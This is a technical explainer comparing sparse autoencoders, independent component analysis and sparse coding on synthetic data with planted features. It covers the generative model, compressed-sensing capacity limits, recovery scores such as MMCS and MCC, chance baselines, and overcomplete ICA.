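# Sparse autoencoders, independent component analysis and sparse coding compared on data with known features

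## How planted data are made and how recovery is scored

Sparse autoencoders, independent component analysis (ICA) and sparse coding are methods for splitting vectors into simpler components. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs, apply them to the vectors inside language models. They hope that each component will stand for something a person can recognise, such as legal terminology or a DNA sequence. ICA looks for directions along which the data vary independently. Sparse coding looks for a set of directions such that any one vector can be rebuilt from a few of them, and it solves an optimisation problem for each vector to find those few. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) also looks for such a set, but it uses a small neural network to find the few directions for each vector in a single pass.

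Nobody can check whether the components these methods find in a real language model are the right ones. Researchers therefore also run the methods on planted data, which are synthetic vectors built by adding up directions the researchers chose. Because they know those directions, they can measure how many each method recovers.

### Activations, features and superposition

A language model turns each token of its input (a word or a piece of one) into a list of numbers, called an activation, and each layer computes a new list from the previous one. In GPT-2 Small (OpenAI, 2019), the list passed between layers has 768 entries, so an activation is a point in a 768-dimensional space. Much interpretability work starts from the linear representation hypothesis, the hypothesis that a model represents each concept, or feature, as a fixed direction in this space. Under this hypothesis, an activation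 is the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by a strength.

At most 768 directions can be mutually perpendicular in 768 dimensions, and a language model presumably needs to represent far more concepts than that. More directions fit if they can overlap slightly. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) cites the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma for the result that the number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Researchers call this arrangement superposition. It causes interference, because an active feature also produces a faint signal along every direction that overlaps with its own. The interference stays small as long as few features are active at once.

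Superposition also makes the decomposition ambiguous. For example, if three features have directions of length one in a plane, at 0, 60 and 120 degrees, the middle direction equals the sum of the other two. An activation along it could therefore come from the second feature alone or from the first and third together. Linear algebra alone can't settle which, but if only one feature is ever active at a time, it must be the second. Sparse coding and SAEs both use sparsity to resolve this kind of ambiguity. Both produce a dictionary, which is the set of directions (atoms) used to rebuild the data, and a code for each input, which is the list of coefficients giving the amount of each atom. In an SAE, each atom belongs to one hidden unit, or latent.

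A trained model comes with no list of its features against which to check such a dictionary. Training adjusts the weights until the model predicts text well, but leaves no record of which directions represent which concepts, or of how many there are. Researchers therefore rely on indirect measures. Decode Research's *SynthSAEBench*, which documents a benchmark with planted features, lists reconstruction error, downstream probes and automated interpretation, and describes them as noisy enough that a new SAE design may look better when it is only different. The linear representation hypothesis may also be false for some concepts, in which case no dictionary of directions would be correct for them.

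Planted data remove both problems but are less realistic. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) presents its benchmark as a lower-bound test, because a method that fails on data built to satisfy the hypothesis is unlikely to work on a real model. Success is weaker evidence, since it shows that a method can handle sparse sums of fixed directions but not that real activations are such sums. The argument from failure also assumes that the planted problem is no harder than the real one. Some planted problems are very hard, and a short calculation below gives an idea of which.

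### The generative model

Nearly every planted data set follows one equation:

x = Ds + b + ε

Here x is the synthetic activation, a vector of M numbers. D is the true dictionary, an M × N matrix whose columns are the true features, usually of length one. The true code s has N entries, of which only about K are nonzero. The vector b is a constant offset, and ε is random noise. Many designs leave out the offset, the noise or both. O'Neill and colleagues use x = Ds, while Chanin and Garriga-Alonso add an offset but no noise.

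In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) draw 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, one for each feature, and keep them fixed for the whole experiment. For each sample, they activate each feature independently at random, with probability 0.00625 in the simplest version. On average, 20 features are active. They give each active feature a random positive strength, multiply its direction by that strength, and add the results to form the sample.

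Designs differ in ways that can favour one method over another. O'Neill and colleagues activate exactly K features per sample and draw their strengths from a standard normal distribution, so about half of the strengths are negative. A latent in a standard SAE cannot take a negative value, so it can represent such a feature for only one sign of its strength, and a second latent with the opposite direction has to cover the other. Sparse coding with signed coefficients can represent both signs with a single dictionary element. Korznikov and colleagues, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, avoid the issue by using only non-negative strengths. The larger designs also let some features fire far more often than others, and the most elaborate ones make features fire together or arrange them in hierarchies.

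Recovering the plan from the data involves two tasks. Sparse inference takes the dictionary as fixed and looks for the code of one input. A common formulation chooses the s that minimises

‖x − Ds‖² + λ‖s‖₁

where the first term is the squared error of the reconstruction, the second is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients (the L1 norm), and λ sets the price of using them. One would rather penalise the number of non-zero coefficients, known as L0, but Gribonval and Schnass (2009), in *Dictionary Identification*, recall that the search for the code with the fewest is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves it efficiently in general. The L1 version is convex, so any minimum a solver finds is a global one.

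Dictionary learning, the task of finding D itself from many samples, is harder because the best dictionary and the best codes depend on each other. Even with the L1 penalty, the joint problem is not convex, so a search can settle in a poor local minimum. Sparse coding alternates between solving for the codes with the current dictionary and improving the dictionary with the current codes. An SAE simultaneously trains an encoder that predicts the codes and a decoder whose columns form the dictionary.

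A bad final score could come from failing to find the dictionary or failing to find the codes. With planted data, researchers can tell which by supplying one of the two. O'Neill and colleagues run their comparison in three versions. In the first, they train encoders directly on the true codes. In the second, they supply the true dictionary and leave only the codes to find. In the third, they supply neither, which is the situation with real activations.

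### Early history of the test

The idea of planting a known dictionary in data and trying to recover it comes from signal processing. Gribonval and Schnass traced the theory to ICA, where many results already guaranteed recovery for statistically independent, non-Gaussian sources in the limit of infinite data. Other researchers had worked out geometric conditions for sparse codes, but those seemed to require a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of atoms.

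Gribonval and Schnass posed the recovery question in the form that interpretability researchers later adopted. They assumed that the data came from a true dictionary and true sparse codes. For each dictionary with atoms of length one, they considered the smallest total L1 norm of the codes that reproduce the data exactly, and asked whether the true dictionary is a local minimum of this quantity. The true dictionary can be identified only up to the order and signs of its atoms, because the data stay the same if two atoms are swapped along with their coefficients, or if an atom and its coefficients both change sign. A recovery score has to allow for this, so most scores in use today begin by matching learned atoms to true ones.

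Their codes followed the Bernoulli-Gaussian model, in which each coefficient is non-zero with a fixed probability p and non-zero values are drawn from a normal distribution. For this model they proved that a true dictionary whose atoms do not overlap too much is, with high probability, a local minimum once the number of samples exceeds a constant times K log K, where K is the number of atoms. The proof covered only dictionaries with as many atoms as dimensions (bases), which rules out superposition. In a small two-dimensional experiment with 1,000 points, p = 0.7 and a cosine of 0.05 between the two atoms, the score had its minima exactly at the true dictionary and its swapped copy, even though many of the points were not sparse.

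*Dictionary Identification* left the overcomplete case, with more atoms than dimensions, to future work, and *On the Local Correctness of L^1 Minimization for Dictionary Learning* (2011) extended the guarantee to it. Both results are local, meaning that a search that starts near the true dictionary can find it. Neither theorem guarantees that a search from a random start will get close to it.

Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge brought the test to neural-network interpretability in 2022 with Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They planted 512 random directions in 256 dimensions, with five active on average and strengths spread evenly between zero and one. Features fired at unequal rates. The recipe was also supposed to make features fire together, but it drew the correlated random numbers only once, so the firing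 rates were correlated but the features had no tendency to fire together. They trained a one-layer SAE on these data with an L1 penalty on its code.

The SAE recovered the planted directions, which slightly surprised the authors. They had thought it plausible that training would find directions that reconstruct the data well but have little to do with the true ones. Recovery worked for penalty strengths from roughly 0.03 to 0.3 and for dictionaries between one and eight times the true size. When the penalty was too weak, the SAE reached a low reconstruction error but recovered the features badly. The authors then looked for signs of success that can be measured without knowing the true features, such as the appearance of latents that never activate, and tried them on a small language model they had trained. Those results differed so much from the results on planted data that the authors called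 for further experiments to explain the gap.

Later tests were mostly harder. Korznikov and colleagues object that earlier tests typically planted only about twice as many features as dimensions, while SAEs on language models use dictionaries with 32 to 256 times as many entries as dimensions. They therefore planted 32 times as many features as dimensions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso instead raised the absolute number of features, planting 16,384 in 768 dimensions, the width of GPT-2 Small.

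### How much a space can hold

Harder tests raise the question of whether the right answer is still there to be found. Compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, gives a rule of thumb. O'Neill and colleagues state it as

M > O(K log(N/K))

which means that the number of dimensions must exceed some constant times K log(N/K). If it does, and if D roughly preserves the length of every sparse vector (the restricted isometry property, which random dictionaries readily satisfy), one can recover the code with high probability.

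There are at least (N/K)^K ways to pick K active features out of N, and K log(N/K) is the logarithm of that number. It measures how much information is needed to specify which features are active, and the M numbers in the activation must contain that information. Increasing the number of simultaneously active features raises the required M much more than adding features to the dictionary does, because N enters only through a logarithm.

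With natural logarithms and the unknown constant set to one, the main test sets compare as follows.

| Planted data | True features N | Dimensions M | Active features K | K ln(N/K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjecture | 512 | 256 | 5 | 23 |
| O'Neill and colleagues | 16 | 8 | 3 | 5.0 |
| Korznikov and colleagues | 3,200 | 100 | 20 | 101.5 |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | 16,384 | 768 | 34 | 210 |

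The 2022 data were easy, with more than ten times the required number of dimensions. The smallest set requires about 5 dimensions and has 8, but it would require 10 and fail if the constant were two instead of one. The largest set would still pass with a constant of three. The set with 3,200 features narrowly fails, since it requires just over 101 dimensions and has 100. Its K of 20 is also only an average, and the number of active features varies between samples with a standard deviation of about 4.5, so roughly half of the samples require more dimensions than are available. A sample in the 16,384-feature benchmark would reach its limit only at about 168 active features.

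This affects the lower-bound argument, because a poor score on 3,200 features in 100 dimensions may reflect either a weakness of the method or a planted problem so hard that the weakness would not show on real activations. Korznikov and colleagues chose the ratio of 32 for realism, but the difficulty does not depend only on this ratio, N/M, and 20 active features in 100 dimensions is dense. An SAE that O'Neill and colleagues trained on GPT-2 Small had 16,896 latents, of which about 36 were active per input. If those were the model's true features, they would require about 220 of its 768 dimensions, close to the largest planted set. The true N and K of GPT-2 Small are unknown, though, and an SAE's own numbers are weak evidence for them.

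An activation can still have a unique sparsest code on the wrong side of the line. Two different codes with K active features each give the same activation only if D maps their difference, which has at most 2K non-zero entries, to zero. For random directions and noiseless data, this cannot happen if M is at least 2K. In the plane with three directions, M is 2, so codes with one active feature are unique but codes with two are not, which explains the ambiguity of the middle direction. All the sets in the table comfortably satisfy this weaker condition; the tightest of the large ones has M = 100 and 2K = 40. Exhaustive search would therefore find the sparsest code in every set, but near the line a practical method such as L1 minimisation may not.

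The condition applies to sparse inference when the true dictionary is known. It doesn't predict whether training will find that dictionary, and it doesn't cover dictionaries too small to hold every feature. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend SAEs with only 4,096 latents for their 16,384 features, because they expect SAEs on language models to be narrower than the true feature set too. For an SAE of that size, the other 12,288 features act much like noise, even if the full problem is solvable.

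### Scores for reconstruction and recovery

Explained variance measures reconstruction. With x̂ for the rebuilt input and E for an average over inputs, it is

1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − E[x]‖²

Explained variance is one for a perfect reconstruction and zero for always guessing the mean. Its formula doesn't use the true features, so researchers can compute it on real activations too, but this also makes it a poor measure of recovery. Without a limit on the size of the code, any M independent directions rebuild every input perfectly, even if none of them is a true feature. A limit does not fully solve this problem. Korznikov and colleagues report an explained variance of about 0.67 for an SAE that closely matched only 3 of 3,200 true features.

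Recovery scores compare the learned dictionary with the planted one. They start from the cosine between each learned direction and each true feature, which is one if the two point the same way and zero if they are perpendicular. Scores differ in how they reduce this table of cosines to one number.

The mean maximum cosine similarity (MMCS), which Conjecture's post used, goes through the true features one at a time. For each it takes the cosine with the nearest latent, then averages over all N:

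MMCS = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(dᵢ, wⱼ)

where dᵢ is a true feature and wⱼ a latent's direction. Nothing stops one latent from serving as the nearest match of several features.

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) closes that loophole by matching latents to true features one to one. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard procedure, chooses the pairs that maximize total similarity, and the score is the average similarity over those pairs. For dictionaries, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use the absolute value of the cosine as the similarity, so a latent pointing exactly opposite to a true feature counts as a perfect match. The number of pairs equals the number of latents (L) or the number of true features (N), whichever is smaller.

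O'Neill and colleagues also compute an MCC on codes, where the similarity between feature i and latent j is the absolute correlation, across many inputs, between the feature's true strength and the latent's activation. The dictionary version tests dictionary learning, and the code version tests inference. A method can do well on one and badly on the other, for instance if its directions are perfect but its encoder often activates the wrong latents.

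The average cosine similarity can be the same whether a method recovered half of the features perfectly or all of them halfway. The share of true features above a cosine threshold distinguishes these cases. Korznikov and colleagues count features above 0.8, which allows an angle of up to 37 degrees, and a threshold of 0.9 would allow up to 26 degrees.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso add two scores that are computed from the latents' side. Uniqueness is the number of distinct true features that are closest to at least one latent, divided by L. It falls when several latents share the same closest feature. The F1 score treats each latent as a detector for its closest feature. Precision is the fraction of the latent's activations in which the feature was present, recall is the fraction of the feature's appearances in which the latent was active, and F1 is their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R), which is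 high only if both are high. The benchmark reports the mean F1 over all latents. A high value is attainable in principle, since simple linear detectors that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained on the true labels averaged 0.97 on the 4,096 most frequent features.

### A worked example

Suppose the data were built from four perpendicular features, and a method has learned four latents. The first two latents are both copies of feature 1. The third points halfway between features 2 and 3, so its cosine with each is 1/√2, or about 0.71. The fourth matches feature 4. A person inspecting this dictionary would probably say that the method found two features, blurred two others into one and wasted a latent.

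| Score | Value | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| MMCS | 0.85 | (1 + 0.71 + 0.71 + 1) / 4 |
| MCC on the dictionary | 0.68 | (1 + 0.71 + 0 + 1) / 4 |
| Share of features above 0.9 | 0.50 | features 1 and 4 |
| Uniqueness | 0.75 | three distinct features for four latents |
| Explained variance | 0.75 | the blurred pair keeps half of its variance |

MMCS is the most lenient measure because it counts the blurred latent for both of its features and does not penalize the spare copy. One-to-one matching counts the blurred latent for only one of the two. The other feature is matched to the leftover copy of feature 1, with which it has a cosine of zero, and this alone lowers the score from 0.85 to 0.68. The share of features above a threshold depends heavily on where the threshold is set, with half passing at 0.8 or 0.9 and all passing at 0.7.

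The explained variance is calculated for four features that vary independently and equally. In that case, the blurred latent can represent the sum of features 2 and 3 but not the difference between them, which loses half of that pair's variance and a quarter of the total. If features 2 and 3 always appeared together with equal strength, their difference would always be zero and explained variance would rise to 1.00, but the dictionary and its MMCS would not change.

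F1 depends on how the encoder behaves. Suppose each feature is present in 10 per cent of inputs, independently of the others, and the blurred latent switches on whenever feature 2 or feature 3 is present. Its recall for feature 2 is perfect but its precision is 0.53, so its F1 is 0.69. If both copies of feature 1 switch on whenever that feature is present, each has an F1 of 1.00, and the average over the four latents is 0.92. If each copy instead switches on for a different half of those inputs, its recall drops to 0.5 and the average F1 drops to 0.76. The dictionary is the same in both cases, and so is the MMCS, so an F1 from one study cannot be compared with an MMCS from another.

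The scores diverge further when the dictionary has fewer latents than there are true features. Without the second and third latents, the example dictionary has one perfect match for feature 1 and one for feature 4. MCC averages only those two pairs, so it is 1.00. MMCS still averages over all four features, two of which have a cosine of zero with every remaining latent, so it is 0.50. At the scale of SynthSAEBench, an SAE whose 4,096 latents exactly matched 4,096 of the 16,384 true features would have an MCC of 1.00 despite missing three quarters of the features. Its uniqueness would also be perfect, and its F1 could be too, but its MMCS would be about 0.35.

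Both conventions are valid. On a narrow dictionary, a user can judge from MCC how far to trust the learned latents, and from MMCS how well they cover the true features. The reverse problem arises when a dictionary is too wide, because surplus latents do not count towards MMCS. An SAE with eight times as many latents as true features could have an MMCS of one even if seven out of eight latents matched no true feature.

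### What chance alone produces

The score of 0.35 is higher than the fraction of features the SAE found, which was a quarter, because a missed feature rarely scores zero. In a large dictionary, some latent will have a small positive cosine with the missed feature by chance.

The cosine between a fixed direction and a random one in M dimensions averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√M, and for large M it roughly follows a normal distribution. The probability that it exceeds a value t is then about exp(−Mt²/2). Among L random latents, the expected number above t is L times that. The largest cosine should lie near the point where this expected number falls to one, so setting L·exp(−Mt²/2) = 1 and solving for t gives

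t ≈ √(2 ln L / M)

For 3,200 random vectors in 100 dimensions the result is 0.40, and for 4,096 in 768 dimensions it is 0.15. These estimates are slightly high because the true distribution has a thinner tail than the approximation. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the exact distribution of the largest absolute cosine, which has averages of about 0.36 and 0.14 in these two cases. Their paper also gives a simpler approximation, √(ln N / M), which omits the factor of two. It would give 0.11 for their benchmark, but they report an overlap of about 0.15 between each true feature and its nearest neighbour.

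An MMCS of 0.4 on the 3,200-feature data is therefore close to what a dictionary of random directions would score, while the same value on the 768-dimensional benchmark would indicate partial recovery. The random score also rises slowly with dictionary width. In Conjecture's 256 dimensions, it is 0.22 with 512 latents and 0.25 with 4,096. Chance matches barely affect counts of features matched above a strict threshold. In 100 dimensions, the probability that any of 3,200 random latents has a cosine similarity above 0.8 with a given feature is below one in a billion, so even a handful of such matches is evidence of learning.

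Random dictionaries score highest on the smallest test sets. With 16 random latents in 8 dimensions, the normal approximation is unreliable, but the exact distribution gives an average largest absolute cosine of about 0.68. One-to-one matching lowers this floor somewhat, because two latents cannot be matched to the same feature. Even so, a dictionary with an MCC of 0.7 on 16 features in 8 dimensions could have learned very little, and a gap of 0.1 between two methods covers a much larger part of the usable range there than in 768 dimensions.

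## Independent component analysis and its limit when features outnumber dimensions

ICA starts from the planted-data equation without offset or noise, x = Ds, and assumes that the entries of s, called sources, vary independently of one another. The standard form also assumes that there are as many sources as dimensions, so D is a square matrix with an inverse. The task is to find that inverse, W = D⁻¹, from the inputs alone, since it turns every input back into its code. Superposition violates the second assumption because it means there are more features than dimensions. Features that tend to fire together violate the independence assumption, which is a separate problem with different symptoms.

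### Centring, whitening and rotation

In a two-dimensional example, feature A points at 0 degrees and feature B at 60. Each is absent from 90 per cent of inputs, independently of the other. When present, a feature has a strength of √10 or −√10 with equal probability, so its strength has a variance of one across all inputs.

ICA first centres the data by subtracting the average input, which is already zero here. It then whitens the data, rescaling them so that they have variance one in every direction and no two coordinates correlate. In the example, the inputs vary most along the line halfway between the features, at 30 degrees, where their variance is 1.5, and least at right angles to it, where their variance is 0.5. Dividing the coordinates along these two axes by √1.5 and √0.5 whitens the data and moves the features from 60 to 90 degrees apart. Whitening makes the features perpendicular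 whenever the sources are uncorrelated and don't outnumber the dimensions, which leaves only a rotation to find.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds perpendicular axes of greatest variance but does not perform that rotation. In the example, its axes lie at 30 and 120 degrees and match neither feature. Correlations cannot determine the rotation, because whitened data stay white under any rotation. Ridgeway (2016) explains in *A Survey of Inductive Biases for Factorial Representation-Learning* that uncorrelated variables are sure to be independent only if they are jointly Gaussian. Otherwise, their higher powers may still be correlated, and ICA uses this information to choose the rotation.

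A weighted sum of independent variables is usually closer to a normal distribution than the variables themselves. The outputs should therefore look least Gaussian when each contains a single source. One measure of this is excess kurtosis, the average fourth power of a centred variable divided by its squared variance, minus three, which is zero for a Gaussian. Each source in the example has an excess kurtosis of 7. An output read at an angle φ from feature A in the whitened plane has

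7(cos⁴φ + sin⁴φ)

which is 7 at either feature and falls to 3.5 halfway between them. The PCA axes lie exactly halfway, at the worst possible angle, and a rotation by 45 degrees puts both on the features.

Sparse sources suit this search because they are far from Gaussian. If a source is non-zero with probability p and its non-zero values are normally distributed, its excess kurtosis is 3/p − 3. This is 27 for p = 0.1 and 477 for p = 0.00625, the firing probability Korznikov and colleagues used.

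Many ICA implementations replace kurtosis, which a few extreme values can dominate, with the average of log cosh. *Learning overcomplete, low coherence dictionaries with linear inference* (Livezey, Bujan and Sommer, 2016) describes log cosh as a smooth version of the L1 norm. So for sparse sources, ICA with log cosh approximately chooses the rotation whose outputs have the smallest total absolute value. Gribonval and Schnass analysed nearly the same criterion for dictionaries with as many atoms as dimensions.

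### Comon's theorem and the FastICA update

Pierre Comon proved in *Independent component analysis, a new concept?* (1994) that if D is invertible, the sources are independent and at most one of them is Gaussian, any linear map that makes the outputs independent recovers the sources, except for their order, signs and scales. Two Gaussian sources can't be separated, because after whitening their joint distribution is the same under every rotation. A single Gaussian source can still be recovered, because once the other sources' axes are fixed, only one axis remains. The theorem applies to the exact distribution of the data, so it doesn't establish how many samples a search for such a map needs or whether the search will succeed.

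FastICA, which Aapo Hyvärinen and Erkki Oja introduced in 1997, is the usual search algorithm. It starts from a random direction w of length one in the whitened space and repeats the update

w ← E[z g(wᵀz)] − E[g′(wᵀz)] w

where z is a whitened input, E is the average over inputs and g is the derivative of the chosen measure, for example tanh for log cosh. After each update, the algorithm rescales w to length one. To find several components at once, it updates them all and then makes them perpendicular again, so that no two settle on the same source.

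With g(u) = u³, the kurtosis version, the update is simple enough to follow by hand. If w contains the sources in proportions c₁, c₂ and so on, a step changes each cᵢ to κᵢcᵢ³, where κᵢ is the excess kurtosis of source i. Cubing increases the largest proportion relative to the others. In the two-feature example, a start 30 degrees from feature A moves to 10.9 degrees after one step, 0.4 after two and about 0.00002 after three. A start exactly on a PCA axis never moves, because the two proportions are equal there. FastICA converges much less readily on language model activations, and Liu and Han (2026), in *ICA Lens*, added row normalisation and a looser stopping rule to make it usable on them.

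The result contains two sets of directions, which Liu and Han call the reading map and the writing map. The reading direction for feature A must be perpendicular to B in the original plane so that B does not affect the output. It points to −30 degrees, and its cosine with A is only 0.87 even though recovery is perfect. The inverse of the reading map gives the writing directions, which coincide with A and B, so a recovery score for standard ICA should use the writing directions.

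### Why a linear map cannot separate more sources than dimensions

Standard ICA looks for perpendicular directions in whitened data, so it returns at most M components when the data have M dimensions. The datasets with planted features that SAE researchers use have many more features than dimensions, so even a perfect run would leave most features without a component.

| Planted data | True features | Most components ICA can return | Largest possible share |
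|---|---|---|---|
| O'Neill and colleagues | 16 | 8 | 50% |
| Korznikov and colleagues | 3,200 | 100 | 3.1% |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | 16,384 | 768 | 4.7% |

MCC would hide this shortfall, since 768 exact matches on the largest set would earn a score of 1.00.

ICA's axes are also unlikely to match features exactly. The axes are perpendicular in the whitened space, but whitening can no longer make the features perpendicular when they greatly outnumber the dimensions. By a standard result on random matrices, if M directions are drawn at random in M dimensions and M is large, the best-fitting perpendicular axes have an average cosine of about 0.85 with them. The average would be higher for a set of features that happened to be nearly perpendicular.

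The earlier example of features at 0, 60 and 120 degrees shows why no other linear map could recover all the features. The middle feature is the sum of the outer two. A detector for it should return zero when either outer feature is present alone, but a linear detector that does so must also return zero for their sum, which is the middle feature. The same argument rules out a linear unmixing map whenever there are more sources than dimensions.

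This argument does not apply to a readout with a threshold. Suppose only one feature is active at a time, with strength one. Reading along 60 degrees gives 1 for the middle feature and 0.5 for each of the others, so subtracting 0.5 and setting negative results to zero gives an output that is positive only when the middle feature is active. SAE encoders have such a nonlinearity, and the codes found by sparse coding are also a nonlinear function of the input.

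The data may still contain enough information to identify the directions. Jan Eriksson and Visa Koivunen, in *Identifiability, Separability, and Uniqueness of Linear ICA Models* (2004), distinguish finding the mixing matrix from separating the sources. If no source is Gaussian and no two features lie on the same line, the distribution of the data determines D up to order and scale, even with more sources than dimensions. In that case, a linear map still cannot recover s. Extra components could therefore help ICA learn a dictionary, but another method would have to find the codes.

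Dependence between features can cause errors even when there are enough dimensions. If the strengths of A and B had a correlation of 0.5, whitening would place the two features 120 degrees apart instead of 90. The best-fitting perpendicular axes would then miss each feature by 15 degrees in the whitened plane. Adding dimensions or components would not correct this error, because whitening treats the correlation between the features as part of their geometry.

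### Overcomplete ICA and duplicate components

Researchers have tried to extend ICA by giving W more rows than the data have dimensions. In standard ICA, the likelihood includes the determinant of W, which keeps the components apart because it falls to zero if two rows coincide. A rectangular W has no determinant, so without a substitute, every row could converge on the same very sparse direction.

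Most versions therefore minimise the sum of a sparsity term on the outputs Wx and a penalty on rows of W that point the same way. The penalties aim to reduce coherence, the largest absolute cosine between any two rows. Quoc Le and colleagues proposed the best-known version, reconstruction ICA, in *ICA with reconstruction cost for efficient overcomplete feature learning* (2011). It penalises the squared error ‖x − WᵀWx‖² because they expected duplicate rows to rebuild the data poorly. In effect it is an SAE that uses one matrix to encode and decode and has no threshold.

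Livezey and colleagues proved that this penalty does not prevent duplicate rows. On whitened data, it is equivalent to summing the squared cosines between all pairs of rows. For example, four rows in a plane can form two perpendicular pairs, with one pair turned by θ relative to the other. Each row has squared cosines of cos²θ and sin²θ with the two rows of the other pair, and these always sum to one. The penalty is therefore the same when θ is 45 degrees and the rows are evenly spread as when θ is zero and the pairs are identical, and both arrangements are global minima. The same happens in any number of dimensions when the number of rows is a whole multiple of the number of dimensions.

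The sparsity term could in principle break the tie in favour of distinct rows, but duplicates also appeared in practice. When Livezey and colleagues used the reconstruction penalty to train 128 components on 64-pixel patches of natural images, about eight pairs were nearly identical.

They proposed raising the cosines to the fourth power instead. In the plane, cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ is 1 when the pairs coincide and 0.5 when they are 45 degrees apart, so duplicates get a larger penalty. Another of their penalties is modeled on the repulsion between electric charges and goes to infinity as two rows align. Score matching, which Hyvärinen published in 2005, needs no explicit penalty. It fits the gradient of the data's log-probability, so it doesn't need the missing determinant and has no sparsity weight to tune.

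### Overcomplete ICA against sparse coding on planted dictionaries

Livezey and colleagues then tested whether these versions recover a planted dictionary. They worked in 32 dimensions and generated true features with low coherence, which makes recovery easier than random directions would. Each sample contained exactly k active features, with strengths drawn from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a normal one. The number of samples was ten times the number of entries in the dictionary matrix, or 20,480 for 64 features. They centred and whitened the data and ran each method from ten random starts. For methods with a sparsity weight, they tried a range of values, and they compared all methods at their best settings.

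Their score is the median angle between learned and true directions after one-to-one matching. They scaled it so that zero means perfect recovery and one means the learned dictionary does no better than an unrelated one from the same distribution. Unlike a raw cosine, the scaled score accounts for how closely directions match by chance in so few dimensions.

With 64 features and k = 12, every method recovered the dictionary well at some setting, though reconstruction-style ICA and score matching were slightly worse than the others. As the number of features grew with k fixed at 12, the squared-cosine penalty failed early and score matching worked only in a narrow range. The other ICA versions performed almost identically to each other. They eventually failed too, while sparse coding continued to recover the dictionary. The improved penalties began to fail when there were more than about twice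 as many features as dimensions, and Korznikov and colleagues plant 32 times as many.

With N = 64 features, sparse coding did well at every number of active features k tested, but the ICA versions did better when more features were active and fell behind sparse coding at k = 6. By the compressed-sensing estimate k ln(N/k), the data with six active features are easier, requiring about 14 dimensions compared with 20 for twelve. The authors call the result counterintuitive because a smaller k normally makes it easier to find which features are active. They attribute it to linear inference but don't derive a mechanism. The result shows that a lack of information in the data did not cause ICA's difficulty at k = 6.

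Dependence between features is also an unlikely explanation. Drawing exactly k features makes them slightly dependent, because the presence of one lowers the chance of another, but for k = 12 of 64 the chance only falls from 18.8 to 17.5 per cent. The strengths were symmetric around zero, so the features remained uncorrelated, and the correlations removed by whitening came only from the geometry of the feature directions.

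The comparison favoured sparse coding in one respect, as Livezey, Bujan and Sommer acknowledge in the journal version of their paper. They generated each input by adding a few features together, which is what sparse coding assumes. Overcomplete ICA fits an analysis model, in which each input is perpendicular to many of the learned directions. They therefore ran a second test on data made to fit the analysis model. Differences between methods were generally smaller there, but the squared-cosine penalty again did no better than the other penalties and often did worse. Planted data for SAE research are also made by adding features together, which puts ICA at a disadvantage on those data.

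### ICA beside sparse autoencoders

The closest recent comparison with SAEs comes from recommendation systems. In *User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes*, Kozaczuk, Dong and colleagues (2026) gave each of 100,000 invented customers between two and six of 75 shopping habits, such as "coffee connoisseur" and "new parent", with known weights. A language model then wrote a purchase history to match each customer's habits, with 5 to 20 per cent of orders unrelated to them. A text-embedding model turned each product name into a vector, and the input was the average of these vectors over a customer's purchases.

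These inputs are only approximately sparse sums of fixed directions. A habit's true direction is the average embedding of the products its followers buy, and each customer's purchases scatter around it. Kozaczuk and colleagues projected the vectors onto between 16 and 128 random directions to vary the amount of superposition. They then compared a 300-latent SAE with FastICA, capping the number of FastICA components at 75 or the number of dimensions, whichever was smaller. They set small FastICA outputs to zero so that both methods had the same average L0.

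In 16 dimensions, FastICA could recover at most 16 of the 75 habits, or 21 per cent. The SAE found a direction with a cosine of at least 0.7 for roughly 80 per cent of the habits. Some of that gap comes from the size of the dictionary. In 16 dimensions, 16 random directions would match only one or two per cent of the habits at that threshold, while 300 would match about 23 per cent, which is still far below the SAE's result.

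With 48 or more dimensions, the SAE still recovered more directions than FastICA, but FastICA's codes matched the customers' true weights better. With 128 dimensions, the authors also measured how well the best single component for each habit identified the customers who had it. FastICA had an average precision of 0.75, compared with 0.53 for an SAE with 512 latents after the authors merged latents with similar directions. They attribute ICA's success to its independence assumption, which they say exactly matches how they assigned habits. This is slightly overstated, because each customer's weights sum to one, so a large weight on one habit leaves less for the others.

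A second experiment replaced the averaged product vectors with 256-dimensional embeddings from a transformer, the type of network behind language models, trained to predict the next purchase. These embeddings had more dimensions than there were habits (75), so the limit on the number of components no longer mattered.

| Method | Match to true weights | Median correlation per component | Habits recovered (cosine ≥ 0.7) |
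|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.58 | 0.28 | 97% |
| SAE after merging | 0.54 | 0.54 | 95% |
| FastICA | 0.53 | 0.62 | 59% |
| PCA | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0% |

FastICA had recovered 95 per cent of the habits from the averaged product vectors. The customers and their habits were almost the same in both experiments, so neither the number of components nor dependence between habits can explain most of the fall to 59 per cent. The most likely cause is the transformer, which does not simply add up the habits' directions. The SAE did almost as well as before, but it also had four times as many directions as FastICA to cover a habit that the transformer had spread out.

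In another run, the transformer had only 64 dimensions, fewer than the 75 habits. FastICA recovered none of the habits, even at a cosine of 0.5, while the SAE recovered 97 per cent at that threshold. FastICA could find at most 64 components, but that limit cannot explain why it missed every habit. Its codes still matched the true weights at 0.36, fairly close to the SAE's 0.41, so its components carried information about the habits. Kozaczuk and colleagues do not explain why the directions it found were so far off.

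Explained variance would have been a poor guide to feature recovery in any of these tests. FastICA whitens the data with PCA, so k independent components span the same space as the first k principal components. In *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a study of satellite image embeddings, the two methods' explained variance agreed to within 0.001. On the habits, however, ICA recovered 59 per cent and PCA 0 per cent.

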